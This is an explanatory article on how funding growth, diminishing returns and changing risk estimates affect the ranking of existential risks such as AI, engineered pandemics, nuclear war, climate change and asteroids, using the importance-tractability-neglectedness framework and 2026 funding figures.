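# How funding growth and changing risk estimates alter priorities among existential risks

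## What it means to rank existential risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The risks that researchers and funders discuss most are advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts. Governments, foundations and individual donors work on all of these, but none has enough money or staff to do everything worthwhile, so each has to decide where an extra dollar or year of work should go. Ranking existential risks here means ordering them by estimates of how much good additional effort on each would do. Each risk is also a cause, meaning something to which people can direct money or labour.

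### Which catastrophes count

The definition covers more than extinction, which affects the ranking. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) lists several outcomes in which humanity survives but loses most of what its future could have held. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. A ranking based only on extinction would leave these outcomes out and would probably place nuclear war and climate change lower.

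Greaves argues that an existential catastrophe is best defined, roughly, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value here means the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The weighting matters because a totalitarian takeover that is very likely to last should count, even though nobody living just after it could be certain that it was permanent. The threshold is partly a matter of choice; Greaves suggests 90% but also regards 50% as reasonable. She also notes that the badness of early extinction is disputed. It follows naturally if the value of a future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, but less clearly on some other views in population ethics. Someone who doubts that early extinction would be bad may still regard permanent tyranny as a catastrophe, and would therefore rank the risks differently.

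### The size of a problem and the value of doing more

A household that wants to cut its heating bill faces a small version of the ranking problem. Suppose most of the heat escapes through the roof, which is already thickly insulated, and a little escapes under the front door, which has no insulation. Suppose also that another layer in the roof would cost $300 and save $10 a year, while a strip for the door would cost $10 and save $20 a year. The roof is still the larger problem, but the household should spend its next $10 on the door.

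Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or labour, given what people already contribute. It can be low for a very large problem if others have taken the best opportunities. For example, mass immunisation of children is among the most effective measures in global health, but governments and several large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives this example in a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers.

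### The three-factor formula

Marginal value is hard to estimate in one step, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three parts. It credits the original framework to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Two of the parts are what 80,000 Hours calls "scale" and "solvability". Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three-factor framework for focus area selection* equates these with importance and tractability, the terms used here.

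- **Importance** is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem.
- **Tractability** is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- **Neglectedness** is how few resources already go to the problem, which sets how large a percentage increase one more dollar is.

Written as an equation:

> good per dollar = (good ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ dollar)

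The terms "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per dollar. The equation is therefore true by definition, and all the uncertainty is in the numbers people put into it.

In a hypothetical example, one risk has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and receives $20 million a year. Another has a 10% chance and receives $1 billion a year. In both fields, 1% more resources would solve 0.01% of the problem.

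| | The 1% risk | The 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: risk removed by solving 1% of the problem | 0.01 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Tractability: share solved by 1% more resources | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Neglectedness: increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 5% | 0.1% |
| Risk removed by the extra $1 million | 0.0005 percentage points | 0.0001 percentage points |

The 10% risk is ten times as large as the 1% risk, but its field has fifty times as much funding, so an extra $1 million removes five times as much risk when it goes to the 1% risk. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of what humanity's future is worth, because every existential catastrophe destroys most of that value and so the benefit of reducing either risk is multiplied by roughly the same amount.

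### Why separate scores mislead

In practice, people often score each factor separately and add the scores. 80,000 Hours provides scoring tables in which two extra points mean a factor of ten. Because this scale is logarithmic, adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. On those tables the 1% risk scores about 25.4 and the 10% risk scores 24, a gap of 1.4 points, which corresponds to the factor of five found above. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of a hundred. By that standard, the gap in the example is too small to determine which risk deserves the next grant.

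Scores go more seriously wrong when assessors don't use the factors' exact definitions. 80,000 Hours warns that the informal version of the framework can lead to double counting. An assessor might count a field's small size twice, calling the field neglected because few people work in it and tractable because so few people have left easy projects available. The equation prevents this by defining tractability in terms of a percentage increase in resources, so that the field's size enters only through neglectedness. An earlier version of the framework lacked this protection. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, the organisation used to score solvability qualitatively, then switched to the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve.

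Importance and neglectedness also have to describe the same problem. If someone counts the risk from all pandemics, natural and engineered, but only the money spent on preventing engineered ones, the problem will look both more important and more neglected than it is. Indirect effort also complicates the count. Little money goes directly to preventing the causes of ageing, but much general biomedical research contributes incidentally. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and then lowers its solvability score, reasoning that other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Including indirect effort also works, as long as the assessor scores neglectedness and solvability on the same basis.

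A high score on one or two of the three factors is weak evidence that a problem deserves priority. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists believe it is very hard to prevent. Neglect is a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as indifference to future generations. They may instead have stayed away because nobody knows what to do. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate because it depends on what future work will achieve. 80,000 Hours considers it sensible to compare particular measures directly when there are good data on their costs and results. It developed the three-factor approach for cases where such data are scarce, such as political advocacy, original research and fields with no proven methods. Most work on existential risk falls into one of those groups.

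### Ord's estimates of 2020

The usual starting point for assessing importance is a table in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the table, Ord estimated the chance that each of several hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Aird (2020) reproduced the figures in a database of existential risk estimates by many authors.

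| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Ord put the total existential risk at about 1 in 6. This includes two broad categories that receive less attention, unforeseen risks of human origin (1 in 30) and other human-made risks such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopias (1 in 50). Each of these estimates is at least twenty times his estimate for nuclear war.

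These numbers are Ord's own judgement. He asked readers not to take them as objective or precise, and wrote that each could easily be a factor of three higher or lower. Errors of that size could change part of the ranking. If the AI figure were three times too high and the pandemic figure three times too low, engineered pandemics would be the larger risk. AI would still rank above nuclear war if its figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, but by a factor of about eleven instead of a hundred. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird doubted that a factor of three was wide enough, and suggested that even after years of research it might still be appropriate to be uncertain about the order of magnitude. He also found it unclear whether the AI figure covered only systems that seize control against their makers' wishes or also the deliberate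 misuse of obedient ones.

Other entries in the database support Aird's doubt. Estimates for AI range from 0.05% to 50%. James Fodor gave the low figure, which covers a single pathway to catastrophe, in a direct reply to Ord, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave the high one. For engineered pandemics, Fodor put the risk of extinction alone at 0.0002%, more than ten thousand times below Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. For asteroids, where astronomers have physical records and well-established models, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had estimated 0.00013% in 2015, almost the same as Ord. The estimators therefore disagree most about the risks that Ord ranked highest. Close agreement does not always confirm an estimate either, since, as Aird cautions, many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

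Even if Ord's figures were perfectly accurate, they would help a funder judge only importance, which is one of the three factors. The funder would still need to know how much money each field has and what more money would achieve.

### Basis points per billion dollars

Many funders and researchers compare results across risks in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Ord's figures put existential risk over the century at 1,000 basis points from AI, 10 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 0.01 from asteroids. The cost-effectiveness of a grant is the number of basis points it removes per billion dollars. In the invented example above, the extra $1 million removed risk at a rate of 50 basis points per billion dollars for the 1% risk and 10 for the 10% risk. These rates are for the next dollar, and they fall as a field grows because returns diminish (perhaps logarithmically,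 with each doubling of resources adding the same benefit). A donor who gave the smaller field $1 billion would multiply its annual budget by about fifty and would remove far less than 50 basis points.

The unit also lets a funder state a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it still makes a grant. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) attempts to set such a bar. It was posted on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Its author was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point, or 10 basis points per billion dollars, where the estimate of the effect was robust. At $300 million per basis point, the author leaned towards funding urgent opportunities. At $1 billion, the author leaned weakly against funding but still favoured research and seed funding, and at prices far above $10 billion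 was opposed. The author called the numbers "very fragile" and added in 2022 that there were more reasons to think the right price was higher than lower. The numbers are best read as one informed person's guess at the going rate.

A price per basis point limits how much is worth spending on any single risk. At $100 million per basis point, eliminating all the asteroid risk Ord estimates would be worth $1 million, and eliminating all the climate risk he estimates, $1 billion. These limits count only the reduction in existential risk. Climate policy has many other benefits, which a donor may have good reason to value separately.

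### Causes and projects

A cause that ranks near the bottom can still contain a good project, as an example in the 2021 post shows despite the low ceiling for asteroids. In the example, someone finds a project that would avert 10% of the asteroid risk for $100,000, with little oversight and negligible chance of harm. Ten per cent of 0.01 basis points is 0.001 basis points, so the project would cost $100 million per basis point, exactly what the author was willing to pay. Causes at the top of the list can also contain many poor projects.

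*A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, by Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020), divides prioritisation into choosing among problems and choosing among the means of tackling them. A ranking of causes is most useful for decisions that people make before they know the particular projects, such as which subject to study or which field a foundation should hire staff to investigate. Once a funder is comparing two applications, the expected effect of each project matters more than the average for its field. The boundary between cause and project is also partly a matter of definition. As 80,000 Hours points out, "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" simply because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and an advocate could raise the rank of almost any problem by describing it narrowly enough.

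### What changes a ranking

Any such ranking holds for a particular date, because both funding and risk estimates change. When a large donor enters or leaves a field, the next dollar becomes a proportionally smaller or larger addition to existing funding. A change in the estimated risk also changes the problem's importance. Both have changed for nuclear war since Ord's book appeared. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a review written almost four years later, Ord judged that the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race had raised the risk. Meanwhile, the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field. If nothing replaced that money, each new dollar became about 1.8 times as large an addition, in percentage terms, as before. If tractability stayed the same, the marginal value of nuclear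 work under the formula rose by the same factor, before accounting for the greater danger of war.

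## Why each extra dollar reduces less risk than the last

The estimate of a 1.8-fold rise in the marginal value of nuclear work assumes that tractability stayed the same as the field shrank. This is equivalent to assuming logarithmic returns, where the good done by the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already in the field. If returns aren't logarithmic, gaining or losing funding changes a field's priority by more or less than the three-factor formula implies.

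### A problem of unknown difficulty

Some problems need solving only once and are unlike anything people have solved before, so nobody knows even roughly how much work they will take. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford, set out a simple model of these problems in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. In the model, each problem's difficulty is the amount of resources needed to solve it, and any smaller amount achieves nothing.

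A funder who knew the difficulty would see a curve that stays flat and then jumps. A funder who doesn't know it has to spread their belief over a range. Cotton-Barratt proposes spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a difficulty between $10 million and $100 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion. He intends this for people who are unsure even of the order of magnitude, and he offers a rough test of whether they are: they should not put more than about 30% of their belief within any single factor of ten. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that resources z will be enough is the share of the range that z covers:

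> chance of success = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Each doubling of z adds the same amount to this chance, so expected returns are logarithmic, even though the actual result will be all or nothing.

Suppose the difficulty lies between $10 million and $100 billion. That range spans four factors of ten, so each tenfold rise in total spending within it adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The next dollar adds 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)), the slope of the curve, where z is total spending so far and x and y are the lower and upper ends of the range. Since ln(10,000) is about 9.2, the next $1 million adds about 0.11 percentage points once $100 million has been spent, and about 0.011 points once $1 billion has been spent.

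| Spent so far | Chance of success by then | Points added by the next $1 million, judged before work starts | Chance that the next $1 million succeeds, if nothing has worked yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 25% | 0.11 | 0.14% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.011 | 0.022% |
| $10 billion | 75% | 0.0011 | 0.0043% |

The last column shows the chance of success when earlier spending has failed. If $1 billion has been spent without success, the difficulty must be higher than $1 billion, which rules out half of the original range and doubles the probability of each remaining value. The figures in this column fall by a factor of five to seven at each step instead of ten, because a funder who is certain that $100 billion will suffice grows more confident of success as spending approaches that limit. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. In that version, the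 chance of success from the next unit of spending is α ÷ z, where z is the amount already spent and α is larger for easier problems. This chance falls exactly tenfold for each tenfold rise in spending.

Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. In the discussion below the post, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the result by the probability that it does. That probability also falls as money is spent without success. If it started at 50% in the example above, it would be one third after $1 billion had been spent without success, and the next $1 million would have about a 0.007% chance of solving the problem.

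Better knowledge of the task changes the shape of the curve. If a project includes a large block of routine work, spending less than that block costs gives no chance of success. If people know a slow but certain method, much of the probability of success is concentrated at that method's cost. However, *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out that treating an uncertain difficulty as known greatly overstates the value of marginal work. Someone who felt sure that the illustrative problem needed between $1 billion and $1.01 billion would give the first $1 million spent beyond $1 billion a 10% chance of solving it, more than four hundred times the figure in the table.

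### A field of many problems

Biosecurity and arms control each contain many problems, and solving any one of them does some good. Cotton-Barratt argues separately that actual as well as expected progress in such a field will be roughly logarithmic. He assumes that the problems' difficulties range smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average as valuable as easier ones, and that no single solution is worth far more than the next best.

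Imagine a field with ten problems that cost about $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. If researchers start with the cheapest, they will spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the rest. Each group provides roughly the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before.

Researchers don't always work from easiest to hardest, so Cotton-Barratt also examines two extremes. With perfect knowledge, researchers would take problems in order of benefit per unit of resources, and returns would still be roughly logarithmic over a central range. With no knowledge, they would work on every problem in parallel, and he finds that returns would then diminish a little more slowly. In one spreadsheet he gave a field 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of resources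 cut the marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. Marginal value falls more slowly in this model because effort concentrates on fewer problems as others are solved. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this matters much in practice, since research usually raises more questions than it answers.

The approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. It also fails where one result outweighs all the others, and he recommends the single-problem model for those cases. AI safety may be one of them if its value depends mostly on one breakthrough.

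### Evidence from science and industry

Nobody can observe how much a grant has lowered the chance of an existential catastrophe, so there is hardly any direct evidence on returns. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) looked to other fields. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be steady over time. Consistent with this, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a constant rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Drug approvals in the United States have also followed a roughly straight line despite exponential growth in resources, though Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear whether running out of easy discoveries fully explains this. He adds that people's quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of their consumption, which fits the theory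 if people buy the most useful things first.

His other main example is the experience curve, also known as Wright's law, under which each doubling of production cuts the cost of a good by a fixed percentage. The economist Matt Clancy puts the fall for solar panels at about 20% for every doubling of the number ever installed. Logarithmic returns would produce such a curve if learning effort is proportional to production and each improvement multiplies the effect of earlier ones. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used earlier data to test how well several laws of technological progress predicted later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a version of Moore's law, in which costs fall at a steady rate over time, did nearly as well. Production tends to grow exponentially, which makes the two laws almost impossible to tell apart, so a good fit doesn't establish that the extra production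 caused the fall in cost.

Whether returns diminish also depends on how output is measured. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so returns measured in doublings have fallen steeply. But a doubling now adds so many more transistors that each researcher contributes tens of thousands of times as many as before. For existential risk, the relevant output is the reduction in probability, measured in percentage points, and neither science nor industry offers a close equivalent.

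One study on Cotton-Barratt's list, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. Square-root returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic ones. Several fields concerned with existential risk are young, so the marginal value of funding them may have fallen less as they grew than the standard assumption of logarithmic returns implies. However, Cotton-Barratt cautions that the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

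### How steeply the value falls

A more general formula covers both kinds of field. If x is the resources in a field and k is a constant that depends on the problem,

> marginal value = k × x^(−η)

The exponent η, the elasticity, sets how steeply the value of the next dollar falls as the field grows. Logarithmic returns correspond to η = 1 and square-root returns to η = 0.5.

| η | Fall in marginal value when resources double | Fall when resources rise tenfold |
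|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times |

The elasticity, η, depends on how many good opportunities a field contains. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives this relationship for a funder who always takes the best remaining opportunity. Suppose the amount of money a field can use at cost-effectiveness q or better is proportional to q^(−α). Once the funder has spent x, the next dollar goes to an opportunity whose cost-effectiveness is proportional to x^(−1/α), so η = 1 ÷ α. If accepting projects half as cost-effective lets the field use four times as much money, α is 2 and η is 0.5. If it lets the field use only twice as much, α and η are both 1. When η is 1 or more, the formula cannot hold all the way down to zero spending, because the first dollars would do an infinite amount of good.

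Funders have used different values. According to the same post, in 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled the returns of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, with an η of 0.375. It later wrote that it treats returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default. A gentler decline is plausible in global health, where proven programmes can absorb large sums.

There is no agreed estimate of how quickly returns to existential-risk work diminish. *Diminishing returns* reports that Michael Dickens, who has written widely on comparing charities, argues that they show no detectable decline. Others have guessed that returns fall faster than logarithmically, citing funders' difficulty finding good projects. That difficulty may be temporary, because returns can fall steeply within a year but stay roughly level over a decade if the number of capable organisations grows with funding.

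Returns can't stay constant forever, because a risk can't fall below zero. In the earlier example, the next dollar spent on the 1% risk reduced it at a rate of 50 basis points per billion dollars. At that rate, $2 billion would eliminate the risk. A finding that returns don't decline can therefore apply only over a limited range of spending.

η determines how quickly new money removes a cause's advantage. In the same example, the 1% risk received $20 million a year, and an extra dollar spent on it did five times as much good as one spent on the 10% risk. At η = 1, that advantage disappears when the smaller field's budget reaches $100 million. At η = 0.5 it disappears at $500 million, and at η = 2 at about $45 million. A funder who accepted every other number in the example could still reverse the ranking by choosing a different η.

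### How much tractability varies

Logarithmic returns also limit how far problems can differ in tractability. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem has a 10% chance of solving it. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would add only 1%, so reaching 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than this. He suggests, for example, that a thousand times the present resources would give humanity far more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and important, neglected problems are rarely that easy. The tractability of most problems worth considering should therefore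 fall within a hundredfold range.

Kwa argues against the claim that a much smaller cause might deserve similar attention because it is much easier to make progress on. He compares Ord's 0.1% estimate of the risk from nuclear war with the roughly 30% that many AI alignment researchers give for AI, which is 300 times as high. Differences in tractability could offset most of that gap only if the two causes were near opposite ends of the range, and anyone who believes they are should have a specific reason.

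The unknown-difficulty model supports the lower end of the range. If a problem could take anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion to solve, doubling the funding adds 7.5 percentage points, close to Kwa's baseline. For a doubling to add only one point, the plausible difficulties would have to span about thirty orders of magnitude, unless, as Kwa allows, the problem might have no solution. He also excludes problems that nobody has a plan for solving, such as teleportation, and those with a different pattern of returns, such as clearing a heap of rubbish, where each tonne costs about the same to remove.

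When a reader asked in the comments on the post whether Kwa had assumed his conclusion, he replied that he had assumed only that tractability changes little with neglectedness, from which the conclusion follows. Kwa also argued that a student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success rarely has less than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours. A critic answered that a student who has tried every tool they know, and can't learn new ones, might reasonably put the chance lower. Past failure is evidence of difficulty, and the critic estimated that researchers had already put at least 100,000 hours into technical AI alignment without agreeing on a solution.

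The hundredfold rule can also mislead people when causes are loosely defined. Suppose that advocates enlarge a cause to include neighbouring problems that are a thousand times as important, almost wholly neglected and almost impossible to solve. Importance rises a thousandfold and neglectedness hardly changes, while under the rule tractability can fall by a factor of a hundred at most. The cause now appears at least ten times better, although the next dollar would pay for the same work.

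### When extra money does more than the last

Returns sometimes increase with spending, at least for a while. *Concave and convex altruism* describes an S-shaped curve that is common in new projects, where progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the best opportunities run out. A gold miner, for example, has to dig through rock before reaching the deposit, and the last of the gold is the hardest to extract. Fixed costs have a similar effect. Suppose an institute costs $2 million to set up and then removes 0.1 basis points of risk for each further $1 million. With a budget of $4 million, it removes an average of 0.05 basis points per million dollars spent, and with $12 million it removes 0.083.

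Very small fields often face an obstacle of this kind. A commenter on Kwa's post had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and could find no organisation working on it. Donors would first have had to fund the creation of organisations able to use their money. The commenter concluded that extreme neglect often goes together with low tractability, so extending the logarithmic curve back towards zero overstates the effect of the first dollars. Another comment gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease emerged, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have produced and distributed billions of doses, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

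Political decisions have thresholds too. A campaign that wins 49% of the votes in a legislature usually gets no law, and votes beyond a majority add little. But if campaigners can't tell how close they are to a majority, each extra vote has some chance of being decisive, so expected returns are smoother than they would be with a reliable vote count. The same reasoning produced the logarithmic curve for a single all-or-nothing problem. In a comment on *Concave and convex altruism*, Carl Shulman argued that uncertainty about how much a project needs tends to restore diminishing returns in expectation.

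Where returns do increase with funding, a donor who gives each dollar to the project with the best immediate result may fund a modest project indefinitely and never give another enough to achieve far more. It makes more sense to compare what projects could achieve at full scale, then fund a project fully or not at all. Small donors also need to coordinate, because if ten people each have $1 million and ten projects each need $10 million, spreading the money evenly could achieve nothing.

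A more basic problem is that some spending does harm. According to a comment on Kwa's post, the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser thought almost all the AI governance projects he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. A policy campaign might, for instance, provoke opposition to better policies. The three-factor formula still works in such a case, but tractability may be negative, and each dollar then does more harm in a small field, just as a helpful dollar would do more good there. A funder has to establish whether a project helps or harms before counting neglectedness in its favour.

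### Cumulative and annual spending

In Cotton-Barratt's models, resources mean everything a field has ever spent. People who compare causes more often use annual budgets, which are easier to find. Both measures give the same rate of diminishing returns for a field whose spending has long grown by a constant percentage. If spending has risen 20% a year for decades, the total to date stays at about six times the latest year's budget, so the two measures double together.

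After a sudden change in funding, the marginal value of another dollar depends on whether returns diminish with annual or cumulative spending. Suppose a field has spent $50 million a year for twenty years, or $1 billion in all, and then doubles its budget. If returns are logarithmic in annual spending, the marginal value halves at once. If they are logarithmic in cumulative spending, the field has spent $1.1 billion by the end of the next year instead of $1.05 billion, so the marginal value is only about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. The MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear work raised the marginal value by a factor of 1.8 on an annual measure. On a cumulative measure, the foundation's past grants still count, so its departure would only slow the decline in marginal value.

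The better measure depends on the kind of work. A proof or a vaccine design remains available after the grant ends, so cumulative spending is a reasonable guide to how much of the easy research is finished. Annual spending is a better guide for disease surveillance and lobbying, which have to continue year after year and lose some knowledge when a team disperses. Most fields contain both kinds of work, so a sudden loss of funding probably raises the value of an extra dollar by less than an estimate based on annual spending, but by more than one based on cumulative spending.

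### Whether neglect is informative

Even where returns diminish, a cause with little money may be no better than one with a lot. Suppose that other funders share a donor's values, understand the causes well and always give where the next dollar does most good. They will keep moving money until the marginal value is the same in every cause they fund. If one cause offers ten times as much benefit per percentage increase in funding as another, it will end up with ten times the money, and an extra dollar will do equal good in either. Causes with no funding will tend to be worse, since these funders have already rejected them. In a comment on the post about Pareto distributions, Cotton-Barratt makes the related point that the best opportunities left in an efficient market for altruism would all be about equally good.

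Defenders of the criterion reply that it was meant only for comparing causes that seem equally important and tractable, in which case a donor should prefer the one with less funding. This is sound if other funders know no more than the donor. If they know more, the difference in funding may reflect something the donor has missed. Suppose the marginal value of a cause is (p + u) ÷ r, where r is its funding, p is the importance and tractability the donor perceives, and u is the part the donor can't see. Two causes both have a p of 10, and their budgets are 20 and 10, so the donor expects the smaller one to have twice the marginal value. But if u is 5 for the larger cause and −2.5 for the smaller, both have a marginal value of 0.75.

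The usual remedy is to look for causes that others neglect for bad reasons, especially because their values differ. There is a strong case that existential risk is one. Governments may care little about future generations, and a government that lowers a global risk pays the whole cost while other countries get most of the benefit. Low government spending is therefore weak evidence that the work is ineffective. The remedy is less useful for choosing among existential risks that the same few foundations have already examined. Those foundations largely share the values of a donor who cares about the long-term future, so if they give little to a risk, they may well have judged the opportunities to be poor.

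### Which spending to count

Neglectedness also depends on whose spending is counted. Governments spend far more on nuclear security than philanthropists do. If, for example, governments spent $4 billion and philanthropists $40 million, an extra $1 million would increase philanthropic spending by 2.5% but combined spending by only about 0.025%. The cause would therefore be about a hundred times more neglected when only philanthropic spending is counted.

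Some argue for counting all the work on a problem, whoever pays for it, because diminishing returns apply to the total. If a philanthropic project were exceptionally cost-effective, a government that already spent billions on the problem could be expected to fund it. A donor can nearly always find an unfunded activity in a well-funded field, but there may be good reasons, not obvious from outside, why nobody has funded it.

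The opposing argument is that philanthropists can fund work that governments can't, such as criticising official policy, lobbying for a different one or giving independent advice. This work may become more valuable as public budgets grow, because there is more money to redirect. If a $1 million campaign has a 5% chance of moving $200 million of government money to better uses, it moves $10 million in expectation. How much good that does depends on how much better the new uses are and whether the government would have moved the money anyway.

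An assessor has to use the same rule for counting spending on every cause. If the nuclear total includes part of the defence budget, the AI total should include the budgets of government departments that regulate technology. Both totals should be discounted for money that does little to reduce the risk. Alternatively, the assessor can count only philanthropic money, but then has to judge importance by only the part of the risk that philanthropists can influence.

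## How much money each risk receives and what the next grant buys

Philanthropists have increased their spending on AI safety much faster than on other existential risks. Their grants to AI safety nonprofits will probably total $1 billion to $2 billion in 2026, while grants to reduce the risk of nuclear war remain in the tens of millions. Both figures are approximate, and the AI totals depend heavily on which grants each source counts.

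### Money for AI safety

In mid-2026 a post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, put the year's total at about $1.6 billion, with $1.2 billion expected from Coefficient Giving and $400 million from everyone else. The post described this split as a rough guess from public information. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), who runs a team of AI grantmakers at Coefficient, expected Coefficient to move about $1 billion to AI work from its main backer, Good Ventures, plus further sums from other donors it advises. The plans that eleven funders have announced or implied for themselves add up to a somewhat higher total.

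| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Published grants, 2025 | about $550 million | AI safety grants by the main funders, without those Coefficient has not published |
| Coefficient's expectation for 2026 | about $1 billion | AI grants from Good Ventures only |
| LessWrong estimate for 2026 | about $1.6 billion | Philanthropic grants to AI safety nonprofits |
| Sum of eleven funders' plans for 2026 | about $1.8 billion | Includes some money twice, because funders give to one another |

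These totals exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and the budgets of government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

The first and last rows suggest that funding more than tripled in a year. The LessWrong post's estimate of recent growth, about 1.6 times a year, would put the 2025 total at $1 billion. Unpublished grants might explain part of the difference, but they can hardly explain all of it, because Coefficient gave only about $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including global health and animal welfare. Funding has therefore probably grown by more than 1.6 times in 2026.

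Missing grants have misled people before. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined the grant databases of several funders linked to effective altruism, removed duplicates and adjusted for inflation. If a funder had published only part of its 2025 grants, the author scaled them up to a full year. The first version showed total giving falling steadily since 2022. Readers pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more in 2025 than the post had estimated, and that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. After adding these sums and two more funders, the author withdrew the claim of a decline. The revised totals for 2024 and 2025 include money that the earlier years leave out, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

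In the same data, Open Philanthropy's grants for AI rose over about five years while its grants for other catastrophic risks stayed roughly level. One reader doubted this because ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear winter, had cut its staff heavily, and two other research groups on global catastrophes had shrunk. The author explained that the breakdown left out smaller funders and that its categories besides AI were mainly biosecurity and related science. Funding for biosecurity could therefore have held steady while funding for research on nuclear winter fell.

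### Money for the other risks

Climate change receives by far the most. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted about $1.9 trillion of public and private climate finance worldwide in 2023. Most of this was investment in areas such as power generation, vehicles and buildings. Investors expect these projects to pay for themselves, and the projects would reduce emissions whether or not extreme warming threatened civilisation. Philanthropic giving to limit climate change is more comparable to the AI figures. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated it at roughly $9 billion to $16 billion in 2023, several times what AI safety receives now.

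Asteroid defence is mostly a government activity. NASA has recently spent around $300 million a year on it, much of that on a space telescope to find dangerous objects. Ord estimates that the existential risk from asteroids is a thousandth of the risk from nuclear war, so the budget makes more sense as protection against smaller impacts that could destroy a city or region.

Philanthropists have spent perhaps $30 million to $50 million a year on nuclear risk since the MacArthur Foundation left the field, far less than governments have spent. Governments also spend billions of dollars a year on biosecurity, but largely to prepare for natural outbreaks, and little of that money goes to preventing deliberate attacks. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the international body supporting the ban on biological weapons had a budget of $1.4 million a year, less than that of an average McDonald's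 restaurant.

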